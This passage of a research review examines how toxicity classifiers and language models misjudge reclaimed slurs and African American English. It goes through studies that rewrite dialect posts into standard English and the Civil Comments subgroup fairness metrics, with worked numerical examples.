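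HolisticBias has a second label, "polarizing", for terms that people in a community argue about. Only five terms have it: "Latinx", "Latine" and three words for hair, such as "kinky-haired". No disability term has it, so readers can see the dispute over "who is deaf" only by comparing the two sources. The "dispreferred" label doesn't justify a high score by itself. "Low-vision" has that label, but "I love low-vision people" hardly seems to deserve the 99–100% that the classifier gave it in the HolisticBias tests.

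### Slurs that members of a group use themselves

Smith and colleagues note that some terms are offensive when outsiders use them but preferred when group members do. Reclaimed slurs are the extreme case. HolisticBias excludes slurs partly because blocklists can catch them, but a blocklist catches every use of a word, including uses by members of the group that reclaimed it.

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, built the QueerReclaimLex dataset to study such uses. From 3 million tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles, they kept those that contained a slur that seemed not to be derogatory and that Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, scored as highly toxic. They replaced the slurs with blanks to make 109 templates, such as "Dear GOD I wish I had another [slur] coworker", and filled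 each blank with eight words in turn, including "queer", "dyke", "sissy" and "femboy".

Six gender-queer annotators labelled the texts, with two annotators per text. They judged every text once as if the author belonged to the group the slur refers to and once as if the author didn't. They considered 15.5% of the texts harmful from an insider and 82.4% harmful from an outsider.

Part of that gap comes from the instructions. They list nine kinds of behaviour that count as harmful only when an outsider does them, including pejorative use of a slur and attacks on a minority. Only two others, causing fear of injury and defending an oppressive system, count for everyone. Annotators who followed this definition had to label most texts by insiders as not harmful. They used their own judgement about outsiders, and were less likely to find harm when the author was quoting a slur, recalling an incident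 or objecting to someone else's abuse.

Dorn and colleagues tested Perspective, Detoxify and three language models that are now several generations old, GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral. They report precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful texts that the model flags. For texts by insiders, GPT-3.5 had a recall of 0.97 but a precision of only 0.18. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.30, compared with 0.27 for flagging every text. For texts by outsiders, flagging every text would give an F1 of 0.90, higher than any of the models' scores. Most of the difference in F1 between insiders and outsiders therefore comes from how often each group's texts are labeled harmful.

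The false positive rate is easier to compare. If P is the precision, R the recall and π the share of texts that are harmful, it equals

R × (1 − P)/P × π/(1 − π).

The table applies this formula to the published figures for insiders and rounds to the nearest 5%. "Clear insiders" refers to the 464 texts that both annotators thought were clearly written by an insider, for example because the author says "us".

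| Model | All texts, text only | All texts, speaker and examples given | Clear insiders, text only | Clear insiders, speaker and examples given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 80% | 35% | 60% | 20% |
| LLaMA 2 | 70% | 20% | 45% | 15% |
| Mistral | 40% | 10% | 30% | 5% |

Dorn and colleagues emphasise that the models did worst on texts by clear insiders, where no F1 exceeded 0.24. But every recall figure for these texts is a multiple of 1/15, which suggests that only about 15 of the 464 were harmful. With so few harmful texts, even a moderate number of false alarms greatly lowers the F1. The false positive rates were lower than for the whole dataset, so the models seem to have used the clues to some extent. They still flagged far too many harmless texts, though the false positive rates would probably be lower for ordinary posts, since Dorn and colleagues chose tweets that a classifier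 had already scored as toxic.

Telling the models only that an insider had written the post made little difference. GPT-3.5's F1 rose to 0.39 and the other two barely changed. (The average fall of 19.8% given in the paper's conclusion doesn't match its table.) The large improvements came when the prompt also included four worked examples with explanations, such as why it isn't harmful for a trans person to recall being called a slur. But recall fell from 0.97 to 0.90 for GPT-3.5, from 0.90 to 0.78 for LLaMA 2 and from 0.65 to 0.28 for Mistral, which had mostly become more lenient.

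The models' scores also depended strongly on the particular slur. Since every template appears with all eight words, a regression can measure how much of the variation in scores the choice of word explains. Word choice explained at least 19% of the variation for the three language models when they were given only the text, and at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' labels.

### What later studies found

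Dorn and colleagues' annotators agreed fairly well, but they had a detailed definition, and the researchers dropped 88 texts on which two annotators gave opposite answers. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) left more to the annotators in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*. They asked 21 people from the groups concerned about 100 texts for each of three slurs: the f-word for gay men, the n-word and the b-word. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, never exceeded 0.33 on any question. It was −0.06 on whether a moderation system should report an outsider's use of the n-word. People can also disagree about who counts as an insider. One trans interviewee didn't reclaim the f-word because it seemed to belong to cisgender gay men.

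Chance and colleagues also compared Perspective's identity attack score with the share of annotators who would report each text. For the n-word, the two differed by an average of 0.42 when annotators imagined a Black author and 0.14 when they imagined someone else. Perspective gave every text with this word at least 0.40. For the f-word, the differences were nearly equal (0.31 and 0.30). For the b-word, Perspective was slightly closer to the judgements about insiders (0.18, compared with 0.22 for others).

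Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026), in *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, report on a competition in which 19 teams tried to detect reclaimed slurs in 4,983 social media posts. Adding users' profile texts, which might show who was speaking, made systems worse in more than half of cases and raised F1 by about 0.03 at most. Many profiles contained only phrases like "Music lover". Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, trained a model to estimate whether a user was LGBTQ+ and fed the result into their classifier, which did no better than an ordinary BERT model.

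The best F1, averaged over reclaimed and other uses, was 0.90 in Italian, 0.78 in Spanish and 0.64 in English, where always answering "not reclaimed" would give about 0.48. Annotators also agreed most in Italian, followed by Spanish and then English. The Italian result may depend heavily on individual words, because a system could do well by memorising which answer goes with each word. In the test posts, the altered spellings "forcio" and "forcia" of an Italian slur were always reclaimed, while "trans" was reclaimed in only 5 of 456 cases.

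### Scoring the word or the use

One position is that a classifier should score a slur as most readers would take it, which is how Perspective's documentation defines the score. Like the classifier, readers often don't know who wrote a comment, and a slur can hurt them whatever the author meant. Guessing the author's identity instead barely improves accuracy and would require platforms to keep track of who is gay or trans. Chance and colleagues oppose such guessing as a form of surveillance.

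Judging toxicity by what "most readers" think can cause errors in both directions. Most readers may see nothing wrong with "wheelchair-bound", which many disabled people dislike, and object to a word that queer people use among friends. Disabled people then have to put up with the first term, and queer people lose posts for using the second.

The other position, that a classifier should score the use in context, is stronger than the poor results on speaker identity suggest, because the text contains much of the context. A classifier can detect that an author is quoting an insult or describing an attack without information about anyone's identity. Current language models should be much better at this than the ones Dorn and colleagues tested. Judging a use depends on who the speaker is only when the text has no such clues.

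For those, a platform can consider where the comment appeared. If q is the probability that an author on a given site is an insider, Dorn and colleagues' labels imply that the share of harmful texts is

0.155 × q + 0.824 × (1 − q).

This is 22% on a forum where nine in ten authors are insiders and 76% on a site where one in ten is. The exact figures mean little, since outsiders who use slurs write different posts from the non-binary authors in the dataset. But they show why the same sentence may deserve different treatment on two sites. A site can set its threshold based on its overall share of insiders, without profiling anyone.

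An auditor should therefore collect two sets of ratings for a reclaimed word, one for uses by members of the group and one for uses by outsiders, and compare both with the score. If the score fits the ratings for outsiders but is far too high for members, as with the n-word in Perspective, adding more examples of the word to the training data won't be enough, because a classifier that sees only the sentence has to give it the same score whoever wrote it.

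## African American English and the rewriting of dialect into standard English

Many Black Americans speak African American English, a dialect with its own grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary, though not all of them do and not in every situation. The dialect is the best-studied case of register distorting toxicity scores. In it, the form of the n-word that ends in -a often just means "man" or "friend", but the distortion also affects sentences without any reclaimed slur. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday" 0.95, although the two sentences mean the same thing in the dialect.

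### From raters' labels to classifiers' errors

Sap and colleagues looked for the cause in two widely used collections of tweets labelled by paid online raters. The first, published in 2017, contains about 25,000 tweets labelled hate speech, offensive or neither. The second, from 2018, contains about 100,000 labelled hateful, abusive, spam or none. Nobody had recorded the writers' dialect, so the researchers estimated it with a model trained on 60 million tweets to identify words typical of neighbourhoods with different racial make-ups. The model gives each tweet one probability of being in African American English and another of being in "white-aligned" English.

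The more likely a tweet was to be in African American English, the more often raters labeled it offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in the 2017 data) or abusive (0.35 in the 2018 data). The correlations with the more serious labels were much weaker, at −0.06 for hate speech and 0.14 for hateful tweets. Excluding tweets with the -a form of the n-word lowered the 0.14 to 0.05. No single word could explain the correlations with "offensive" and "abusive".

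These correlations don't prove that raters misjudged the dialect. The team behind the 2017 data collected its tweets by searching for words from Hatebase, an online list of hate speech terms. Some of these words, such as "yankees" and "bird", are usually harmless. If the search found dialect tweets mostly through swear words and other tweets mostly through words like "yankees", dialect would be correlated with offensive labels even if the raters made no mistakes.

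Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on held-out tweets. The 2017 classifier labelled 46% of the non-offensive dialect tweets as offensive, compared with 9% of the non-offensive white-aligned tweets. The 2018 classifier's corresponding rates for the label "abusive" were 26% and 4.5%. The opposite error was more common for white-aligned tweets. The 2018 classifier failed to flag 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that raters had marked as hateful, abusive or spam, compared with 4.2% of such tweets in the dialect.

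The reported false positive rates for African American English may be too low, because the researchers measured them against the raters' labels. If a rater labeled a harmless tweet in the dialect offensive and the classifier did too, the classifier's error counted as a correct prediction.

The researchers also applied the 2017 classifier to tweets by people who had stated their race. It gave Black writers' tweets an average probability of 20.0% of being offensive, and white writers' tweets 13.5%. When they sorted a different set of tweets by dialect, the averages were 38.7% and 18.5%. The gap was wider by dialect than by race, as one would expect if the style of writing raises the score, since Black writers also write many tweets in standard English.

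### Telling raters about the dialect

To test whether raters' ignorance of the dialect affects their labels, Sap and colleagues had new raters judge 1,351 tweets from the two collections. One group saw only the text, another saw the text and the tweet's likely dialect, and a third saw the text and the writer's likely race. Each tweet got five ratings per group. The table shows how often raters answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

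| What raters saw | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Text and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Text and likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

With "maybe" counted as half a "yes", both kinds of information significantly reduced the first measure, from 0.55 to 0.44, but only information about race significantly reduced the second, from 0.33 to 0.25.

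The result is harder to interpret because raters who saw the dialect or race also read instructions saying that the n-word in its -a form and the suffix "-ass" are harmless in African American English or when Black people use them. Some may have applied this rule without changing their own view of the tweet. An experiment could separate the two effects by showing one group only the dialect label and another only the note about vocabulary. About three quarters of the raters were white, and Sap and colleagues mention that some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

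The experiment shows that raters can label the same tweets quite differently depending on what they know. A classifier trained on labels from the text-only group would learn a stronger link between the dialect and offence than one trained on labels from the other groups.

### Swear words and grammar

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found similar gaps when they trained simple classifiers on five labelled datasets. They applied these classifiers, which were based on words and short phrases, to tweets by people who write mostly in African American English or mostly in white-aligned English. The gap was largest for the classifier trained on the 2017 data, which labelled 22.2% of tweets in the African American English group as hate speech or offensive, compared with 8.4% in the white-aligned group.

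Among tweets containing the n-word in its -a form, this classifier labelled 57.8% of the dialect tweets as hate speech and 41.8% as offensive, compared with 64.5% and 34.7% of the white-aligned tweets. It flagged more than 99% of the tweets in both groups, so the dialect affected only which label a tweet got.

The word contributes to the overall gap because it is 15 times as common in the dialect tweets, but it appears in only 2.25% of them. The b-word appears in 1.7%, compared with 0.5% of white-aligned tweets. Even if the classifier flagged every tweet with either word, the two words would account for at most about 3.5 points of the gap of nearly 14 points. The rest must come from other wording or from real differences in how abusive the tweets were. Davidson and colleagues couldn't rule out such differences because nobody had rated these tweets for abuse.

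Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tried to separate vocabulary from grammar. They trained one BERT classifier on the 2017 data and another on the 2018 data, and applied both to 50,000 tweets with a probability of at least 0.9 of being in African American English. To test vocabulary, they replaced each swear word in these tweets with a milder word of similar meaning, chosen with the help of word vectors trained on dialect tweets. They could do this for about 6,000 tweets.

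The grammar test used tweets containing at least one word or phrase from a list typical of four features of the dialect: auxiliary verbs ("we was", "finna"), aspectual markers such as the habitual "be" in "he be working out", preverbal markers such as "ain't", and syntactic properties such as multiple negatives. The table adds up the two harmful labels for each classifier.

| Tweets in African American English | Number | 2017 classifier: offensive or hate | 2018 classifier: abusive or hate |
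|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 29% | 25% |
| With swear words | about 6,000 | 99% | 96% |
| The same tweets with swear words replaced | about 6,000 | 66% | 57% |
| With dialect auxiliary verbs | 4,169 | 29% | 26% |
| With aspectual markers | 1,211 | 29% | 27% |
| With preverbal markers | 1,893 | 29% | 27% |
| With syntactic properties | 138 | 28% | 22% |

Replacing the swear words reduced the share of flagged tweets by 33 percentage points for one classifier and 39 for the other. Tweets with the grammatical features were flagged about as often as dialect tweets in general.

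The evidence about grammar is weaker than it looks, because every row compares dialect tweets with other dialect tweets. A tweet without any of the listed phrases may contain other features of the dialect that raise its score just as much. The lists also include "wanna" and "gonna", which are common in casual English generally. Harris and colleagues recommend comparing each construction with its standard equivalent in future work.

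Swear words can't be the whole explanation either. The published percentages imply that the classifiers flagged about 20% and 16% of the dialect tweets outside the roughly 6,000 that contained swear words. Most of the reworded tweets had no swear words left, but the classifiers still flagged 66% and 57% of the reworded set. People who swear may also write more hostile tweets, and the classifiers may associate some of the replacement words with offence. One friendly tweet became "Nah you my man bruh" after rewording, and one classifier still labelled it offensive and the other abusive.

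Whether flagging a swear word is an error depends on how the label is defined. Harris and colleagues use a definition of offensive language that includes any text with profanity, harmful or not. A classifier that calls "I saw his ass yesterday" offensive would be correct under that definition, but a website would be wrong to hide the sentence because of that label.

In *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Bose, Pandey and Fund (2023) repeated the vocabulary test but couldn't recreate the original list of replacement words. They confirmed that the classifiers flagged tweets without swear words less often, but found that the size of the effect depended heavily on the replacements.

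Swearing doesn't always mislead classifiers. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes how four models, two of them commercial, performed on HateCheck. The models handled harmless profanity, as in "That's a great fucking idea", almost perfectly, but their accuracy on harmless uses of reclaimed slurs was only about 18% to 40%. HateCheck tests only for hate, so a toxicity classifier might do worse on the profanity. But the contrast suggests that models can learn that a swear word is often harmless if their training data has enough harmless examples. It has fewer such examples for words that are harmless mainly within one community.

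The effect of register may therefore come largely from label skew in the dialect's vocabulary. The -a form of the n-word raises the score for much the same reason that "gay" did in the Wikipedia comments. An auditor measuring the dialect's contribution to a score has to change both its words and its grammar, then check that nothing else has changed.

### Measuring the effect with paired texts

Comparing average scores can't separate the effect of dialect from the effect of content. For *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran the open classifier Toxic-BERT in November 2025 on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard English. The average toxicity scores were 0.279 and 0.148, a ratio of nearly 1.9 that the paper gives as 1.8. But the tweets weren't matched for content, so differences in topic could explain some of the gap. Ghimire also assumed for the analysis of false positives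 that all 20,000 tweets were harmless. The median score for the African American English tweets was only about 0.05, so a minority of tweets with high scores must have raised the average.

Lexical normalisation avoids the problem by comparing each text with a version of itself:

1. Rewrite the text in standard English, changing only what belongs to the dialect. Any insult, its target and the strength of feeling should stay the same.
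2. Have speakers of the dialect judge whether the two versions mean the same and are equally offensive, without showing them the scores.
3. Score both versions with the same classifier.
4. Subtract the score of the rewrite from that of the original, and average the differences over many texts.

For "I saw his ass yesterday", the toxicity scores of the original and its standard English rewrite differ by 0.95 − 0.06 = 0.89. A single pair shows little about the dialect as a whole, because the result may depend on one word. An auditor therefore needs many texts with different vocabulary.

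An auditor testing an identity term keeps the term in both the dialect comment and its standard English rewrite. Suppose a harmless dialect comment containing "bisexual" scores 0.80 for toxicity. If the rewrite scores 0.25, most of the excess came from the dialect. If the rewrite scores 0.75, the auditor should look for another cause, such as the term itself.

Scoring two more versions of a comment can separate the effect of grammar from that of vocabulary. Ghimire's examples include "She at the library studying" and "She is at the library studying", which differ only in grammar. Suppose the comment about bisexual people scores 0.76 with only its grammar standardised, 0.30 with only its words standardised, and 0.25 with both standardised. The original grammar then adds about 0.04 or 0.05 to the score, and the original words add about 0.5. Harris and colleagues would have needed pairs like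 these to show that grammar makes no difference.

### When a rewrite changes more than the dialect

Rewriting a tweet in standard English can remove an insult along with the dialect. Harris and colleagues changed the b-word to "people" in a tweet saying that certain people "don't mean us NO good". One classifier had labelled the original offensive and another had labelled it hate speech, but both labelled the new version normal. The b-word can be an insult or a casual way to refer to women, so the change in labels may be partly a correct response to a milder tweet.

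Of the 50 rewrites they inspected, 78% had lost all their swear words and kept exactly the same meaning. With so few tweets, the true share could be about 65% to 87%. Even a moderate number of bad rewrites can distort the average. Suppose 100 pairs have an average difference in toxicity score of 0.30, but in 20 of them the rewrite removed a real insult and lowered the score by 0.70. The other 80 pairs have an average difference of (100 × 0.30 − 20 × 0.70)/80 = 0.20, so the full set overstates the register effect by half.

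Rewriting can also remove clues about the speaker. Changing "you my [n-word]" to "you my man" removes a sign that one Black person is probably addressing another. The rewrite may be just as friendly, but it can no longer be used to test whether the classifier recognises a friendly use of the original word. Raters should therefore judge a text's effect on its reader as well as what it states.

Rewriting text from one dialect into another can also produce sentences that nobody would write. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give answers people prefer. They started with 1,843 prompts in standard English, each with a better and a worse answer, and converted the prompts and answers into African American English using ten rules for grammar and ten for pronunciation spellings.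 They measured accuracy as how often a reward model gave the better answer the higher score. All 17 models were less accurate on the dialect versions, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 12.

All 17 models also scored the standard versions of the answers higher than the dialect versions, by an average of 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations, which is large. But when Mire and colleagues tested 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models scored standard English significantly higher, nine scored the dialect significantly higher, and two showed no clear difference.

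The rules may have produced text that was odd as well as dialectal. Students who speak the dialect rated the output of the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. A model might score such text low because it is unfamiliar, much as the HolisticBias classifier gave odd scores to "tannin women". The human-written pairs were mostly tweets without a prompt, whereas reward models normally score answers to prompts. The two tests therefore differ in several ways, and neither settles how much the dialect itself lowers these models' scores. An auditor who uses rule-made text could add a control with equally odd spellings unrelated to any dialect.

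Starting from real dialect text avoids part of this problem, because then only the standard version is artificial. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) takes this approach with 17,479 tweets. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, rewrote each tweet in standard English and then translated the result back into the dialect. If the back-translation gets a different label from the original, the difference may come from a change in meaning during translation, so the study sets the tweet aside. It also keeps only back-translations that native speakers of the dialect found natural. Its measure of consistency is

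P(label of standard version = label of original | label of back-translation = label of original).

Suppose that 80 of 100 tweets get the same label in their original and back-translated versions, and that the standard English version also gets that label for 60 of those 80. The consistency is then 60/80, or 75%. A change of meaning in translation is unlikely to explain the other 20, since back-translation would have had to undo it.

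The study applied this measure to six open language models that labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral. After filtering, the standard version got a different label in 13% to 48% of cases, depending on the model. Between 82% and 95% of the disagreement remained, so the researchers conclude that translation errors explain only a small part of it. The same method would work for toxicity labels, though the percentages might not be similar.

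The drawback of using the filter in a toxicity audit is that it tends to discard texts whose label changes easily. Many of those texts will have scores close to the threshold, where dialect is most likely to determine whether a website hides a comment. An auditor should report results with and without the filter.

In the study's human check, three native speakers judged whether 2,000 tweets had kept their meaning after being rewritten. All three agreed in 91.3% of cases. That figure could be high even if they often agreed that the meaning had changed, so an auditor should also report the share of pairs they judged to have the same meaning.

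Language models may also standardise more than an auditor wants. After the beginning of a dialect tweet, all six models assigned a higher probability to a continuation in standard English than to one in the dialect. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, five of them gave "I'm going to stay in my room" a higher probability than "Imma stay in my room". When the models had to choose explicitly, Gemma 3 chose the dialect 63% of the time. These tests compare continuations, so they don't show how often a model would change a user's text when asked to edit it. But a model that favours standard English in this way might well standardise the words when an auditor wants only the grammar changed. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* likewise found that six older models handled standard English better than the dialect when converting between the two.

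The preference for standard English was strongest for multiple negatives such as "ain't nobody". Harris and colleagues found no evidence that these make a toxic label more likely, but they had only 138 tweets with syntactic features. Both results may be right, because a model can assign a construction a low probability without classifying it as toxic.

### Using rewrites to correct labels

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, used rewriting to correct labels in the 2018 data. They assumed that a dialect tweet and its standard English version should have the same label. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, rewrote the tweets in standard English, using four example translations as a guide. When a classifier labeled the rewrite of a toxic dialect tweet non-toxic, the researchers changed the original tweet's label to match.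 They changed 954 of the 8,260 dialect tweets labeled toxic, or 12%.

Some of the corrections are convincing. For example, "Retweet if you fuck with this" became "Retweet if you like this", which is what the phrase means. Other rewrites replaced the n-word with "guy" or left out "yo ass". Three of the researchers checked 50 of the new labels and agreed with 84% of them on average. If that rate holds for all 954 new labels, about 150 are questionable.

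Zhou and colleagues then trained a classifier on the corrected data and compared it with two others, one trained on the original labels and one trained only on tweets that were hard for an earlier model to classify. The second used the automatic method that best reduced false positives for the dialect. The last three columns show how often each classifier flagged tweets by people who had stated their race.

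| Classifier | False positives, dialect tweets | Black writers flagged | White writers flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 5.4 points |
| Hard tweets only | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 5.3 points |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 3.7 points |

Correcting the labels helped more than the other methods, and it keeps the dialect in the training data with more examples labeled harmless. Deleting words, as others tried with identity terms in the Wikipedia comments, leaves a model without such examples to learn from.

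The improvement doesn't prove GPT-3 found the right tweets. Every correction changed a dialect tweet from toxic to non-toxic, so changing 954 such labels at random would probably also have made the classifier more lenient towards the dialect. A random control like the one Dixon and colleagues used for their Wikipedia passages would show how much the choice of tweets matters. The method is also partly circular, because the classifiers that judged the rewrites learned from the same raters' labels. A tweet could keep a wrong label because its rewrite still contained a word those raters disliked.

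The test labels come from the same raters as the training labels, so the drop in the corrected classifier's F1 from 92.3 to 91.6 could mean either that it got worse or that it stopped repeating some of the raters' mistakes. Checking which would require new labels from people who know the dialect.

Zhou and colleagues presented the experiment as a proof of concept and warned against using it in practice. GPT-3's training data probably contained little African American English, and the model could add toxic language to its translations. Newer models should produce better translations, but a rewrite may still not deserve the same label as the original.

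### Rewriting posts before scoring them

An auditor uses a rewrite only as a test sentence and discards it after scoring. A platform could automatically convert every dialect post into standard English before its classifier scores it, while still showing the public the original. Conversion requires no retraining, so it would work even with a closed commercial classifier, and it might reduce false positives quickly.

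*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* argues against translating the input into standard English because this erases the dialect without removing the bias against it. The classifier would still score "I saw his ass yesterday" as toxic if it received the sentence untranslated. The platform would be treating the dialect as an error to correct before a post can get a fair score, and the writer would depend on a translation they never see and can't challenge.

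Rewriting posts into standard English also risks missing abuse. A system that replaces the n-word with "guy" may do so regardless of who wrote the post. This is a reasonable translation among friends, but it removes the attack if a white user directs the word at a Black user. Raters in an audit can find and exclude such a pair of original and rewrite, but a deployed classifier scores only the harmless rewrite, and nobody notices the mistake unless the target reports it.

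Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, surveyed 104 Black Americans and had 228 annotate African American English text written by language models. They found that participants favoured choice and autonomy over when software uses the dialect. The study is about text that models write, but a platform that rewrites users' posts without asking takes away a similar choice.

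Some alternatives, such as correcting labels and activation steering, change the model instead of the text. Activation steering adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it processes a text. In the 2026 study, steering increased the share of tweets that got the same sentiment label in both varieties by 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model, but no model came close to full consistency.

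A platform that can't change its classifier could still use rewriting as a check. It would score a post both as written and as rewritten in standard English and, if only one version crossed the toxicity threshold, send the original to a moderator who knows the dialect. The moderator could restore a harmless post that scored as toxic only in its original wording, and still block a post whose insult was lost in the rewrite.

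## Civil Comments and re-annotation by members of the groups mentioned

Collecting new labels from members of the group a comment mentions is a more direct way to check whether its label is right than rewriting the comment. Researchers at Google did this for part of Civil Comments, a public dataset of about 1.8 million reader comments from a now-closed news commenting platform.

### How unevenly the dataset covers identity terms

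Crowd raters labelled every comment in Civil Comments for toxicity. *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification* (Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues, 2023) reports that 144,334 comments, or 8% of the total, are toxic. It also reports that 247,581 comments contain at least one of the 50 identity terms from the templates of Dixon and colleagues, and that 11.9% of these comments are toxic.

The table shows 13 of the 50 terms, with 95% intervals from Wilson's formula.

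| Term | Comments | Toxic | Toxic share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| old | 39,336 | 3,778 | 10% (9–10%) |
| white | 38,408 | 8,641 | 22% (22–23%) |
| black | 19,300 | 4,470 | 23% (23–24%) |
| muslim | 10,531 | 2,274 | 22% (21–22%) |
| gay | 6,250 | 1,860 | 30% (29–31%) |
| homosexual | 1,367 | 368 | 27% (25–29%) |
| deaf | 889 | 123 | 14% (12–16%) |
| lesbian | 481 | 156 | 32% (28–37%) |
| sikh | 288 | 23 | 8% (5–12%) |
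| queer | 129 | 24 | 19% (13–26%) |
| bisexual | 110 | 22 | 20% (14–28%) |
| latinx | 12 | 0 | 0% (0–24%) |
| nonbinary | 2 | 0 | 0% (0–66%) |

The counts for the eight rarest terms total only 561. "White" alone appears in 29% of the toxic comments that contain any identity term, so a classifier's average error over all 247,581 comments depends heavily on how it handles that word. For "bisexual", an auditor has 88 harmless comments for estimating the false positive rate and 22 toxic ones for the false negative rate. If a classifier missed 5 of the 22, its true false negative rate could be from 10% to 43%.

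Label skew also differs between datasets. Of the comments that contain "bisexual", 20% are toxic in Civil Comments, compared with an estimated 1 in 38 in the Wikipedia data. Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference. For "gay", the toxic share is 30% in Civil Comments and about 58% in the Wikipedia data. An auditor therefore can't use the toxic share from one dataset to explain the scores of a classifier trained on another.

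Searching for words misses many comments about a group. Borkan and colleagues, who published the dataset, had raters label the identities referred to in 450,000 of its comments. The raters found 10,997 comments that refer to gay or lesbian people, although "gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual" appear in at most 8,098 of the full 1.8 million. Human readers also recognise phrases such as "same-sex marriage". The researchers used a model to preselect some of the 450,000 comments for identity content, so the labelled subset doesn't show how common each group is in the whole dataset.

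### Five metrics and six scores

Borkan and colleagues call the AUC within a group the subgroup AUC. In their names for the two comparisons between a group and the rest of the data, "positive" means toxic and "negative" means harmless.

- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments from the rest of the data with the group's harmless ones.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless comments from the rest of the data with the group's toxic ones.

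Each AUC is the probability that the toxic comment in a random pair scores higher. The other two metrics, the average equality gaps (AEGs), compare comments with the same label:

AEG = 1/2 − P(comment from the rest of the data scores higher than comment about the group).

The negative AEG uses only harmless comments, and the positive AEG uses only toxic ones. A value of 0 means that comments about the group tend to score neither higher nor lower than the remaining comments with the same label, and +0.5 means that every comment about the group scores higher than all the remaining ones.

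Suppose a classifier gives six comments these scores:

| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| About the group | 0.40, 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Rest of the data | 0.10 | 0.60, 0.80 |

The group's toxic comment scores above both of its harmless ones, so the subgroup AUC is 1 and suggests no problem. The BNSP AUC is also 1, because the group's toxic comment, at 0.75, scores above the background harmless comment, at 0.10. But the group's harmless comment at 0.70 scores above the background toxic comment at 0.60, which puts one of four pairs in the wrong order and reduces the BPSN AUC to 0.75. The negative AEG is +0.5, since both of the group's harmless comments score above the background harmless comment. The positive AEG is 0, because the group's toxic comment scores between the two background toxic comments.

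If the 0.70 were 0.50, the BPSN AUC would be 1 and only the negative AEG would show the upward shift. A site that hides comments scoring above 0.55 could ignore this shift, but a site that sorts comments by score would still rank the group's harmless comments below other harmless comments.

All five metrics can miss a difference between a group's scores and the rest. Borkan and colleagues simulated a group whose scores were more spread out but had the same averages and didn't overlap with scores for the opposite label, and none of the metrics detected the difference.

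The choice of metric can also change which classifier people prefer. Ashktorab and colleagues showed 24 machine learning practitioners three toxicity models. When they saw only overall accuracy, 88% of the practitioners chose the standard model. After they saw accuracy for comments about particular groups, half chose a model trained to treat groups equally.

### Perspective's first and sixth toxicity models

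Borkan and colleagues used these metrics to compare the first version of Perspective's toxicity model with the sixth, which Jigsaw had built using the method of adding harmless text. The table shows the results on the 77,000 template sentences.

| Term | BPSN AUC, first | BPSN AUC, sixth | Negative AEG, first | Negative AEG, sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | +0.50 | +0.45 |
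| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | +0.48 | +0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | +0.47 | +0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | +0.41 | +0.32 |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | +0.35 | +0.41 |
| queer | 0.99 | 0.98 | +0.28 | +0.38 |

In the first version, a harmless sentence with "homosexual" outscored a toxic sentence without it 57% of the time. The sixth version reduced this to 9%. But a harmless sentence with "gay" still outscored a harmless sentence without it 97% of the time, barely less than before, and the gaps for "bisexual" and "queer" grew. The update mostly moved harmless sentences with these terms below toxic ones, but they still tended to score higher than other harmless sentences. The two versions may also differ in ways unrelated to the added text, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

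Both versions did worse on real comments than on the templates, and the groups differed more. Some of the extra errors may be due to ambiguous comments, since the templates are meant to be clearly toxic or clearly harmless. For most groups, the sixth version improved on comments under 100 characters but changed little across comments of all lengths. This is roughly what one would expect, since Jigsaw had added most of its harmless text to balance short comments. For groups for which it had added no text, such as Black and Asian people, performance didn't improve even on short comments.

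### When the labels are wrong

All five metrics depend on the labels being correct. Suppose raters had mistakenly labelled as toxic the group's harmless comment that scored 0.70. That comment would drop out of the BPSN AUC, which uses only harmless comments from the group and toxic comments from the rest of the data. The group's remaining harmless comment, at 0.40, scores below both of those toxic comments, so the BPSN AUC would rise from 0.75 to 1 and hide the classifier's mistake. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that labels aren't always reliable, which is one reason they also used templates.

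According to Ashktorab and colleagues, the median comment in Civil Comments had four raters. Researchers usually count a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters did, so two people can decide the label of such a comment, and they may know little about the group it mentions. LGBTQ people made up about 4.5% of the US population at the time of the Google study. If raters were a random sample of that population, 83% of comments with four raters would have no LGBTQ rater.

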